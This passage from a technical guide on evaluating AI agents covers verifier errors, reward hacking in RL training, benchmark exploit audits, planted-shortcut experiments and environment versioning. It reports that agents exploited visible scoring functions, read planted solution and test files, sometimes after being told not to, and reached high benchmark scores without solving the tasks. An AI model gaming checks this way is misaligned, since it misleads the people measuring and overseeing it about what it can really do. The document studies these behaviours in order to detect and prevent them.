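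In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had an attacking model try to write changes that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified problems without fixing the bug. Rajan then compared how each passing change and the official fix behaved when run. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the problems had a passing change that behaved differently from the official fix. With the stronger Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8%. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, and the 57.8% falls to 21.8% if only inputs mentioned in the bug report count. The attacker also saw part of the official fix, which an ordinary agent wouldn't.

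These figures describe what the tests permit, while the f in the formula depends on what agents do. Rajan also checked 1,344 passing changes by leading models on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and confirmed only 12 as wrong. A different audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE trials. The two audits used different trials and standards of proof. Rajan's count is a lower bound because it required a difference in behaviour and agreement from three model reviews. Even so, the estimates are so far apart that the number of false DeepSWE passes is still unknown.

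### Comparing the final state

The refund suite mainly uses state comparison, which suits agents that change records. Test designers can easily get this method wrong by checking for signs of an action instead of its effect. CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on web applications, counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a database log, even if the database had not executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5%.

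A correct final state contains the requested changes and no others. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two benchmarks check for unrequested changes. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as payments and music, and WorkArena has agents fill in office forms in a browser.

Abrich made one deliberate change to each task's reference solution. Some changes left out a step or entered a wrong value, while others kept all the requested work and added something nobody had asked for. Abrich then ran the altered solutions using the benchmark's normal actions. A separate check read the resulting records before the benchmark's verifier scored them, so a pass counted as an error only if the records showed a wrong effect.

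The verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value. They were much worse at catching extra work. In AppWorld, runs that repeated the last action passed in 39 of 48 tasks. The repeat added no counted change in 33 of these, but in six it did. Three of the six sent a coworker a second request for the same payment, and three added a song to the queue twice.

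When WorkArena's verifier ran only once, after submission, it accepted all 36 valid runs in which Abrich filled in an extra field. A WorkArena script flags changes to other fields, but it stores the flag in the web page. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the verifier checks for it. When the verifier ran after every field entry, it caught more additions but still missed all eight runs in which a text or reference field came last. Storing the flag outside the page fixed the problem in all 12 runs tested.

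Abrich designed the changes after reading the verifiers' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make errors that the verifiers miss. In older AppWorld runs, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request made the same request twice, but all 29 failed, so none earned an undeserved pass. The repair for AppWorld is simple in any case. One extra check per template, on the number of new records, rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

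The refund suite already requires exactly one new refund and no other changed rows. This strictness has drawbacks. Some values, such as timestamps and record numbers, properly differ between trials, so the developers have to tell the verifier to ignore them, and it could then miss a real error in an ignored field. They also have to list every acceptable final state. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task after it found a gap in the policy and gave the customer a better solution than the expected one.

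For similar reasons, Anthropic advises against checking that an agent called its tools in a set order. An agent that reads the refund policy before looking up Dana's order has done nothing wrong.

### Model judges and rubrics

The database doesn't record what the agent said. If the agent refunds the kettle correctly and then promises Dana a 20-dollar voucher that doesn't exist, the database still ends in the correct state. The team could have a language model read the transcript and answer a list of questions, such as whether the agent explained the refusal correctly and whether it promised anything the policy doesn't allow. The model can recognize a correct explanation in any wording, but it can also be wrong, and its verdict may change from one run to the next.

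Refund specialists can measure a judge's errors by labelling a sample of transcripts themselves. Suppose they label 200, of which 150 contain a correct explanation and 50 don't. The judge accepts 141 of the correct explanations (t = 94%) and 12 of the incorrect ones (f = 24%). It agrees with the specialists on 179 of the 200 transcripts, or 89.5%, even though it accepts nearly a quarter of the incorrect explanations. The team should report t and f separately, particularly because incorrect explanations become rarer as agents improve, and a judge that accepted everything would then agree with the specialists most of the time.

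Judges are less reliable on some questions than a team might expect. Rajan had a judge decide whether newly written software tests would block known wrong fixes. Of the 61 "yes" verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 31 were correct. Abrich cites AgentHorizon, a benchmark of judges, in which the model that was best at detecting harmful side effects correctly identified the mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs with such effects.

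Anthropic recommends grading with a program where possible and with a model judge otherwise. It also suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when the transcript doesn't contain enough information. The refund team can therefore use the database check for the amount and the card, and the judge only for the conversation. The team should instruct the judge to treat the transcript as evidence, because the agent wrote much of it and might include text that influences the verdict.

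### When the agent has trained on the verifier

All these errors matter more if the agent has trained with the same verifier. Training raises q by getting the agent to do more tasks correctly, which raises p, or to fail in ways that the verifier accepts, which raises f. The second is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. It doesn't require an intention to cheat, because if a wrong trial scores 1, Group Relative Policy Optimization makes the choices in it more likely, exactly as it would for a correct trial.

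Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this makes an agent worse. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.) They assume that the verifier accepts all correct work, so t = 1. If h is the share of passes that are false, the agent's true success rate is q(1 − h). It falls whenever

q·h′ > (1 − h)·q′

where the primes mark rates of change during training. The left side is the correct work lost as passes shift towards false ones, and the right side is the correct work gained as passes become more common. For example, if the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% while the false share of passes rises from 10% to 30%, true success falls from 54% to 49%.

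Training can also make false passes more common. They contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of all passes, so training reinforces them more strongly as that share grows.

In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. The researchers first taught the model a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and answers it would reject. After 20 rounds of further training with this verifier, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

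Testing on new tasks didn't reveal the problem, because the same verifier scored them. Moya and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. Suppose two retailers use the same refund environment, with a verifier that doesn't check which card receives the money. If only one retailer cares about the card, some passes are wrong for that retailer, while every pass is correct for the other. Both get the same scores and the same trained agent, so a program that sees only the training record can't distinguish between them. If it raises an alarm for the retailer that cares, it must raise one just as often for the other. Detecting the wrong passes without also raising false alarms therefore requires information about correctness from outside the verifier.

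The digit experiment deliberately made the shortcut easy to find. A less artificial study, Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), found much less damage. Zhang trained a small coding model twice on the same 250 short Python problems. The reward for one version came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the reward for the other came from about 105 additional tests per problem. Zhang chose the main comparisons in advance and repeated each training run with five random seeds.

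The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on held-out problems, the model trained with them finished only 0.20 points behind the model trained with the stronger tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. In Zhang's audit, about half of the programs counted as falsely rewarded were wrong, while the rest reflected faults in the additional tests or differences that didn't matter. False passes didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. The training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to seek them out.

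Both studies used small models and short tasks, so neither shows what happens when a capable agent trains for a long time. How much the agent's performance suffers probably depends on whether it can find a shortcut that works across many tasks. Either way, the inflated score is a problem for testers. Zhang's model was nearly as good as the better-trained one, but testers relying on the original tests would have overestimated it by about eight points.

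Faulty rewards also get into published training data. SWE-smith released records of successful coding attempts that its developers had used to train a model. Rajan compared 873 of these attempts with the official fixes, and a model reviewer judged that 6.9% were wrong fixes that had passed the tests. A second model then reviewed the same evidence. Both models judged 6.4% of the attempts wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. No person checked these labels. Three published training methods also use AppWorld tasks that include duplicate payment requests, and would give full reward for a duplicate.

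### Full marks without solving a task

An agent can also attack the scoring system. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks, in which an automated agent looked for ways to get a high score without doing the work. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored about 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task.

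A summary by daily.dev lists seven classes of flaw. Some benchmarks didn't separate the agent from the program that scored it, or supplied the answers along with the tests. Some ran untrusted input as code, or accepted results reported by code that the agent controlled. The remaining classes were model judges that the agent's text could influence, weak text matching, and mistakes in the scoring logic. The researchers treat the lack of separation between agent and scoring program as a systemic problem. The earlier checklist study had found a serious case of it in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the agent had access to the files used for scoring and could score 100% without completing any job.

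The Berkeley team built an agent to look for weaknesses, while most agents under test are trying to do the task, so the team's results don't mean that the published scores on these benchmarks are fraudulent. But ordinary agents do sometimes exploit the scoring. Buntz reports METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to 100% of runs on certain research-engineering tasks where they could see the scoring function.

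The team later turned its method into a scanner called BenchJack. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that the scanner found at least one major flaw in each of ten benchmarks. BenchJack can also alternate between finding weaknesses and repairing them, which brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% within three rounds in benchmarks whose basic design was sound. The remaining tasks aren't proven safe, since a stronger attacker may find what the scanner missed, as Sonnet 5.5 did in Rajan's study.

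### A better verifier for testing

The refund team should therefore test its agent with a verifier that was not used in training. The training verifier may be quick and simple because it has to score many thousands of trials. The testing verifier runs far less often, so it can compare the whole database, check the card and use a judge for the conversation. Ideally, different people would write it from the policy rather than copy the training code, which could carry over the same mistakes.

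The team can run both verifiers on the same trials. If the training verifier's score rises from 80% to 92% while the second verifier's stays at 78%, somebody should read the trials on which the two verifiers disagree. The second verifier will gradually become less independent if the developers keep choosing the agent version that scores best on it, because they are selecting for its errors too, though much more slowly than a training algorithm would.

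Scoring should also happen outside the agent's sandbox, the closed-off computing space where it works. When Dana's conversation ends, the evaluation harness stops the agent, copies the database to a machine the agent has never had access to, and runs the verifier there. This protects the answers and the scoring code, but it doesn't close ordinary gaps in the checks. As Abrich points out, a duplicate payment request passes the checks without any tampering with the verifier.

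Hidden checks make it harder for an agent to tailor its work to the test. The agent shouldn't see the code that checks for one refund of 40 dollars, but it must be able to work out the correct refund from the request, the policy and its conversation with Dana. OpenAI's audits found many tests that checked for requirements the agent hadn't been given, which mostly penalizes correct work.

Before using a verifier, the developers should run it on outcomes that they know are wrong, because the reference solution shows only that it accepts one correct result. For Dana's case, these could include a refund to another card, two refunds for the kettle, a refund for both items, and a correct refund along with a changed delivery address, all of which must score 0. Rajan did something similar on 40 scientific tasks by altering the reference results in known ways, and found five verifiers that accepted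 clearly wrong output. An AI agent's hour-long search had earned no passes on the four of those tasks that it completed, so testing known errors can reveal gaps that an attacker misses.

New checks need testing too. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block wrong fixes, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result also rejected the official fix. Adding them unchecked would have lowered f by lowering t. Larger repairs can still leave false passes. After SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, Rajan's attacker found false passes on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

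Because no verifier is perfect, the team should regularly have specialists judge a random sample of trials without seeing the scores. Suppose that 500 trials produce a pass rate of 83%, and specialists review 50 passes and 50 failures. They find that 45 of the passes were correct and that five of the failures were correct as well. The estimated true success rate is

0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.10 ≈ 76%

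with a standard error of roughly 3.6 points if the reviewed trials are independent. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the passes, so if the specialists have time for more, they should mostly review passes. Many teams do the opposite, because a failed trial looks like a problem to solve and a passed one doesn't.

Audits can also improve training. Moya and colleagues used correctness labels for some of the accepted answers to adjust each update, making the known errors less likely without slowing the growth in reward. With labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, the digit model reached 95.2% correctness, compared with 2.2% without the adjustment. Those labels were always right, unlike the labels of human reviewers, who sometimes make mistakes.

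### Planted shortcuts

Reviewers may miss reward hacking, particularly when the final result looks normal. Another approach is to plant a shortcut in the environment and record whether the agent takes it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text-based games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave agents a simulated file system containing shortcuts such as the solution to a puzzle or the opponent's private instructions. Software between the agent and the game recorded every use of a shortcut, so nobody had to interpret the transcript.

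In a test of 12 models on 21 games, agents used a shortcut at least once in an average of 17.2% of three-game sessions. This hack rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments, most models used shortcuts more often as games got harder. Explicitly forbidding shortcuts reduced the rate but not to zero.

The researchers also report a win rate for games without any hacking, as a measure of honest ability. This rate can overstate the ability of the agents that hack most. If an agent uses shortcuts mainly in hard games, leaving those games out makes the remaining ones easier on average.

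Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. They placed each task's solution and tests in a folder with a note describing what the files were for, and monitored access to them. With no further warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions cut this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files cut it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of tasks without a warning and in 59.8% with the general instruction. It still opened the folder in 16.3% of tasks when told not to read it.

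Opening a file isn't always dishonest. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the work without them. Results from runs with a warning are therefore stronger evidence of misconduct, but they may undercount it, because the monitoring records only the planted shortcuts and an agent might have found another.

An agent's hack rate also depends heavily on the kind of shortcut. On one existing test, where the only way to pass was to contradict the instructions, four of the five models hacked 78–100% of the tasks. The same four hacked at most 2% of the tasks on another existing test. A low hack rate with one planted shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low with others.

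The refund agent's developers could copy a few existing tasks and add a record that the agent can open, labelled as the expected test result. They would log each time the agent opened the record and check whether it still asked Dana about her headphones. These copies should have their own score and stay out of the main 100 tasks, because a correct refund wouldn't show that the agent can handle refunds if the answer was visible.

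## Holding the environment constant and versioning its changes

Even with sound tasks and a sound verifier, Monday's 78 and Thursday's 83 are comparable only if both sets of trials ran under the same conditions. If the server was overloaded on Monday, a lighter load on Thursday may explain more of the extra passes than the new prompt does. The team's results record lists the agent, the simulated customer and the limits, but it helps only if every trial actually ran under those conditions, and it can easily omit others that affect the score.

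### What two runs must share

Two runs are the same test if they differ only in the change under study. In the refund shop, the team has to hold the following constant.

| Condition | How to fix it | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Restore every trial from one saved snapshot | Dana Reyes's kettle already has a refund |
| Random seeds | Derive each task's seed from its name | Adding one task changes the random draws in others |
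| Container image | Refer to it by digest, not by a label such as "latest" | A rebuilt image contains different database software |
| Package versions | Install exact versions when building the image | A new library rounds amounts differently |
| Clock | Set it to the task's date | The kettle is no longer within the 30 days |
| Network | Block it, or allow only listed addresses | An outage elsewhere costs the agent passes |
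| Model | Record its exact dated name, temperature and reasoning effort | A provider's update looks like an effect of the prompt |
| Agent harness | Record its version and every setting | It starts summarising long conversations sooner |
| Limits | Set memory, processors, time and tokens | Slow or memory-hungry trials fail on one day only |

The environment's date must stay fixed because it can change which outcome is correct. Dana's kettle arrived on 3 March, so the last day for a refund is 2 April. If the shop used the real date, the correct outcome would change from a refund to a refusal on 3 April, and the verifier would fail every agent that correctly refused. The database, the system prompt and the simulated customer all need the same date. If the harness put today's date in the prompt while the database's date stayed fixed, the agent would see an order from months ago.

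If all the tasks in a run draw their random numbers from a single seed, adding a task near the beginning uses up some of the numbers and changes the ones every later task gets. Giving each task its own seed prevents this, though two identical runs will still produce somewhat different scores because the language models' output varies.

Models tested in the same harness can still run under different settings. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several models in Terminus-2, which summarises the conversation when the free space in the model's context falls below a threshold, 8,000 tokens by default. They raised the threshold to about 131,000 for two open models because the summary sometimes came too late to leave room for another turn. The change was sensible, but a reader who saw only "Terminus-2" beside each score wouldn't know about it.

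### Clean resets

The starting state is hard to keep constant because every trial changes it. Suppose the harness fails to reset the database after Dana's first trial. In the second trial, `get_order` shows the earlier refund for the kettle, and a good agent declines to pay again. The verifier requires one new refund, so the agent fails even though it acted correctly. If the verifier instead counted all refunds on the order, an agent that did nothing would pass.

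Agents can also learn from what earlier trials left behind. Anthropic's January guide to agent evaluations mentions internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history, a repository's record of changes, from previous trials. In the refund shop, a log of past conversations would give an agent a similar advantage, since it would show that Dana's headphones have been opened.

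Leftover state can make trials fail together, too. Suppose the harness spreads the 100 tasks evenly over five servers, and old log files have a 5% chance of filling a server's disk before the run, which would fail all 20 of its tasks. The average loss is five passes. If each task had its own independent 5% chance of failing, the average would be the same and the standard deviation would be

√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2 tasks

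When whole servers fail, it is

20 × √(5 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 9.7 tasks

Most runs lose no passes, but about 23% lose 20 or more. A team that treated the 100 trials as independent would badly underestimate how much its score can vary for reasons unrelated to the agent.

The usual remedy is to run each trial in a separate container with a fresh database. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft benchmark that runs agents in isolated tool sessions and scores the records they leave behind. The benchmark also tests whether an agent can succeed twenty times in a row, which is meaningful only if every attempt starts from the same records.

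A reset has to cover the database as well as caches, queued emails, uploaded files and any memory the agent harness keeps between conversations, since all of these can carry information from one trial to the next. A simple way to check for leaks is to run the suite several times in different random orders. If tasks pass more often late in a run than early in it, something is probably leaking between trials.

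### Six resource settings on one benchmark

Memory and processor limits can change an agent's score by more than the gap between leading models. The best evidence is an experiment in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

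The two setups enforced the same specification differently. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends memory and processor capacity for each task. Software that runs containers takes two numbers, a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended amount for both, so a momentary spike in memory could end a trial. The leaderboard's hosting provider let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

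Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. These are the results at three of the settings.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

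Giving containers up to three times the specified resources mostly made the test more stable. Fewer containers crashed, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the trials that had been crashing would have failed anyway.

Above that level, the success rate rose by almost four points while infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6. Even if every trial saved from a crash had passed, that would account for only 1.6 points of the gain. The rest, if it isn't chance, came from trials that had previously finished and failed. With more memory, an agent can install large packages and run memory-intensive subprocesses and test suites, so approaches that used to fail begin to work.

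One task asks agents to fit a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another, to data. Some agents begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages. This works under generous resource limits, but under tight ones the container runs out of memory before the agent starts writing its solution. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Tight limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, while generous limits favour those that make good use of heavy tools. A tester could reasonably want to measure either ability, but a score reported without the resource limits doesn't show which one it reflects.

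The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic varied memory on 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Scores were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, which fits with these tasks needing fewer resources. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models, though the size of the effect varied, and it hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

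Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately for each task. The limit should be high enough to prevent accidental crashes, but close enough to the guarantee that scores at the two settings differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the specification met that condition.

The condition is weaker than it sounds, because a p-value of 0.40 means only that the experiment didn't detect a difference, and a team with few trials would fail to detect one at almost any setting. Scores across the moderate range of settings still spread over nearly two points, about the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard. Agents in a comparison should therefore run under the same guarantee and the same limit. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than three points until the setups are documented and matched.

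The refund agent does little computing of its own, so memory probably matters less for it. The number of simultaneous conversations may matter more, because 100 agents querying one database server could slow it until tool calls time out. The team could run the suite with 10, 50 and 100 conversations at once to see when the score starts to fall.

Time of day may also affect pass rates. Anthropic noticed them fluctuating over the day, probably because its model service responds more slowly when busy, though it hasn't measured this formally. If both versions of the refund agent are still available, the team can alternate their trials in a single session so that any slowdown affects both about equally.

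### What a time limit measures

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a score for its agent, OB-1, that seemed to put it at the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The maintainers then noticed that the company had set every time limit to 30 minutes. Most tasks normally allowed five minutes. The change lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, shortened it for three and left two as they were. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the maintainers believed that the company had acted in good faith and removed the score until the company reran the test. OB-1 came first again with the correct limits, so it hadn't needed the longer ones to lead, but nobody could have known that from the original submission.

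Elsewhere the time limit does explain a lead. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed trials on a repaired version of the benchmark ran out of time. The share was 68% in the Claude Code harness and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, though each harness ran different models. These figures exclude trials that ended in infrastructure errors, roughly 27% of the original total.

At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2. With up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five. Most of Codex's apparent advantage in problem-solving was therefore due to speed. Extra time helped several small open models less. They solved more tasks at first, then levelled off with many still unsolved.

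The right time limit depends on what the score will be used for. Customers won't wait an hour for a refund, so the refund team should keep its ten-minute limit even if a longer one would raise the score. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model can solve a problem at all needs a limit that capable agents seldom reach. The Terminal-Bench maintainers took this approach in version 4.0, released in August 2026, by allowing eight hours for every task.

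When one limit is relaxed, another can still hold an agent back. Under version 4.0, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still occasionally ran out of time, and it also exceeded the limit on output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for the stronger Opus 5. Sonnet 5's score might have been higher if the maintainers had turned on a setting that allows longer output.

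### Defects in 28 of 89 tasks

Fixed conditions don't help if the task itself is faulty. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted checks and attempts to exploit its scoring before its release in November 2025. Within months, its public trackers held more than 50 open defect reports. Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks and found 28 that needed repair. The repaired set came out in May 2026 as version 2.1.

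The defects fall into three classes, and a task can have more than one. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the verifier didn't match. One verifier, for example, required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, but that requirement wasn't in the instructions. In 12, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a package or a web page. In eight, the environment was defective, often because the reference solution, the verifier or a valid attempt by an agent hit the memory or disk limit.

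Agents did much of the searching for defects. One gathered each task's files, records of past trials and users' complaints. Another assigned a defect class and proposed a repair, and a third reran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. Human maintainers made the final decision. They had reason to be careful, since only 57% of the tasks the agents flagged were repaired, and the agents missed 29% of the repaired tasks. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because their findings helped determine which tasks the maintainers repaired.

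A separate check avoids that circularity. The agents reviewed 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, and flagged 14. People then reviewed all 34 by hand and confirmed 12 of those. They also found faults the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. Agents can evidently save maintainers a lot of reading, but a task they don't flag may still have faults.

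Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions to measure the effect of the repairs. The agents' ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would be an identical order), but individual scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved by as many as three places. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, probably because 19 of the repaired tasks were hard, and an agent that rarely solves hard tasks gains little when one becomes solvable.

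Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates. On one of them, which asks for a single file that works as both a C and a Python program, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old verifier had often rejected valid solutions. Repairs also removed undeserved passes. In a typesetting task, a broken build had left the verifier without the correct text to compare against, and the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

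Two teams can repair the same task and end up with different tests. Before version 2.1 came out, the Chinese AI company Z.ai published its own corrected version of the benchmark. Both versions repair the same 11 tasks in which the instructions and the verifier disagreed. Z.ai changed the instructions to state what the verifier checked. The version 2.1 team more often changed the verifier to accept any correct solution, reasoning that extra instructions give away part of the answer. Z.ai also adapted the task environments to Claude Code, and reports that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

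### Telling drift from a worse agent

A task drifts when its behaviour changes after release because something it depends on has changed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with ready-built container images to prevent this, but agents could use the internet, so some tasks still depended on packages and pages outside the images. Terminal-Bench (2026) counted nine drifted tasks in its release note for version 2.1, and the later paper counted twelve.

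Drift and regression look the same in a score. Suppose the refund agent's nightly score falls from 83 to 71, though nobody has changed the agent. The team can run the reference solutions to see whether the shop has changed. If any now fail, the fault lies in the shop or the verifier. If they all pass, the simulated customer or the agent's model may have changed. When a provider offers no fixed model version, the team can also test the agent with a second model that it hosts itself. If the score falls only with the provider's model, the provider has probably changed it.

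Reference solutions are also more dependable than an AI reviewer for detecting drift. When Buchanan and colleagues had cheaper models classify the tasks, the models agreed only weakly on which ones had drifted, scoring 0.21 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The team therefore relied on rerunning the reference solutions, which failed wherever the audit found drift.

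That check can still miss drift that affects only the agents. For example, an agent in the refund shop might look up delivery dates on a courier's website. If the courier redesigned the page, the agent might fail, but the reference script would still pass because it already contains the date. Reference scripts should therefore fetch information the way an agent would, where practical.

### Saturation and the move to version 4.0

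A benchmark is saturated when the best agents pass nearly all of its tasks, so their scores are close together. *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the project, gives this history.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, more carefully selected tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
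| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New and harder set |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, others revised |

The Terminal-Bench maintainers built version 3.0 largely because of saturation. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 83.8% and 78.9% on version 2.1, a gap of 4.9 points. On version 3.0 they scored 33.8% and 21.1%, a gap of 12.7 points. A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also scored lower on a later version. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists it at 87.4% on version 2.1, and it scored 58.2% on version 4.0.

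In version 4.0, the maintainers dropped two tasks as saturated because every class of model in every family of the latest generation had solved them five times out of five. They removed two more because models refused to do them, two because solutions had become public, and two because of unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

Removing saturated tasks changes scores even when the agents stay the same. Suppose both versions of the refund agent always pass the same 20 tasks. Without those tasks, scores of 78 and 83 out of 100 become 58 and 63 out of 80, or 72.5% and 78.75%. The gap grows from five percentage points to 6.25, but the versions still differ by only five tasks, so the evidence for a real difference between them is no stronger. The benefit of removing the tasks is that the team runs a fifth fewer trials.

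A task that every agent passes is of little further use on a public leaderboard, but the refund team can move it to its regression suite.

### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Terminal-Bench 4.0 came only a month after 3.0 and added no tasks. Its number follows semantic versioning, a convention the maintainers had adopted from software in which each part of a three-part number has a fixed meaning. In Terminal-Bench's scheme, the part that goes up determines what users should do with their old trials.

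| Part that goes up | What changed | Old trials | Example in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1.0.0 to 2.0.0) | Anything the agent works with: tasks, prompts, data, tools or resources | Rerun | The policy now states which delivery date counts |
| Second (1.0.0 to 1.1.0) | The verifier | Regrade | The verifier accepts another valid way to split a gift-card refund |
| Third (1.0.0 to 1.0.1) | Documentation, repairs to unreliable reference solutions, pinned dependencies | Reuse | The instructions for running the suite are clearer |

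Version 4.0 changed the task set and the resource limits, so old trials needed rerunning and the first digit of the version number had to go up. By the same rule, version 2.1 should have been called 3.0, because it changed instructions and resource limits in many tasks.

To make regrading possible, version 3.0 runs the verifier in its own container, on files the harness saves from the agent's container at the end of each trial.

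Pinning a dependency, listed under "reuse", means fixing it at an exact version. The old trials can be reused if they ran with that version. If the dependency changed between those trials and the pinning, they ran in a different environment, and rerunning them is safer.

The scheme can save a lot of money, because a full run of a leading model on version 4.0 often costs several thousand dollars. Shaw (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, tells users to rerun only new or significantly changed tasks, and to cite the exact version beside a score. If five refund tasks change, the team can rerun those five and combine the results with the old ones for the other 95. The combined score is sound only if the agent's model, the harness and the simulated customer have not changed since the old trials.

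The scores of two models tested on both versions 3.0 and 4.0 show why the exact version matters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% on 3.0 and 37.3% on 4.0, while Fable 5 scored 33.8% and 44.5%. Dropping tasks can't fully explain Fable 5's rise, because its scores correspond to about 25 of 74 tasks on 3.0 and about 29 of 66 on 4.0. The repaired tasks and longer time limits probably helped it, though different reasoning settings and luck could also have contributed. Snorkel AI gives a margin of 3.8 points each way for both models' scores on 4.0, so their ranges just overlap. Comparing Sol's score on one version with Fable 5's on the other would give a meaningless gap.

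A new version also makes it harder to track progress over time, because its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. When the refund team releases version 2.0 of its suite, it should run at least one old agent on both versions. If that agent scores 83% on the old suite and 76% on the new one, the team knows that a new agent's 80% on version 2.0 isn't a decline from 83%. A single agent gives only a rough conversion, because repairs to a suite can change agents' scores by very different amounts, as they did in Terminal-Bench.

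Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, faced the same problem when it changed several of the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index on 27 October. It launched a separate index at the same time to track progress on one continuous scale. The main index kept Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was still the latest version.

### Frozen copies and live services

Drift would mostly disappear if every environment were a frozen copy with its own database and websites and no outside connections. A frozen refund shop behaves the same in March and June, but it contains only what its developers copied. Real services have outages, redesigned pages, odd error messages and limits on how often a program may call them, and an agent that has never encountered these may handle them badly.

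Live internet access is easiest to justify when finding information is part of the job. Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents the open internet because its maintainers think agents show their abilities best with their full set of tools. Programmers can look up documentation at work, so a test without the internet would measure a different kind of programming.

The drawback of testing on a live service is that the score depends on the service that day as well as on the agent, so an unchanged agent could pass one month and fail the next. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* mentions an early task that involved downloading a YouTube video. The site's bot protections kept changing, so nobody could reproduce the results, and version 2.0 left the task out.

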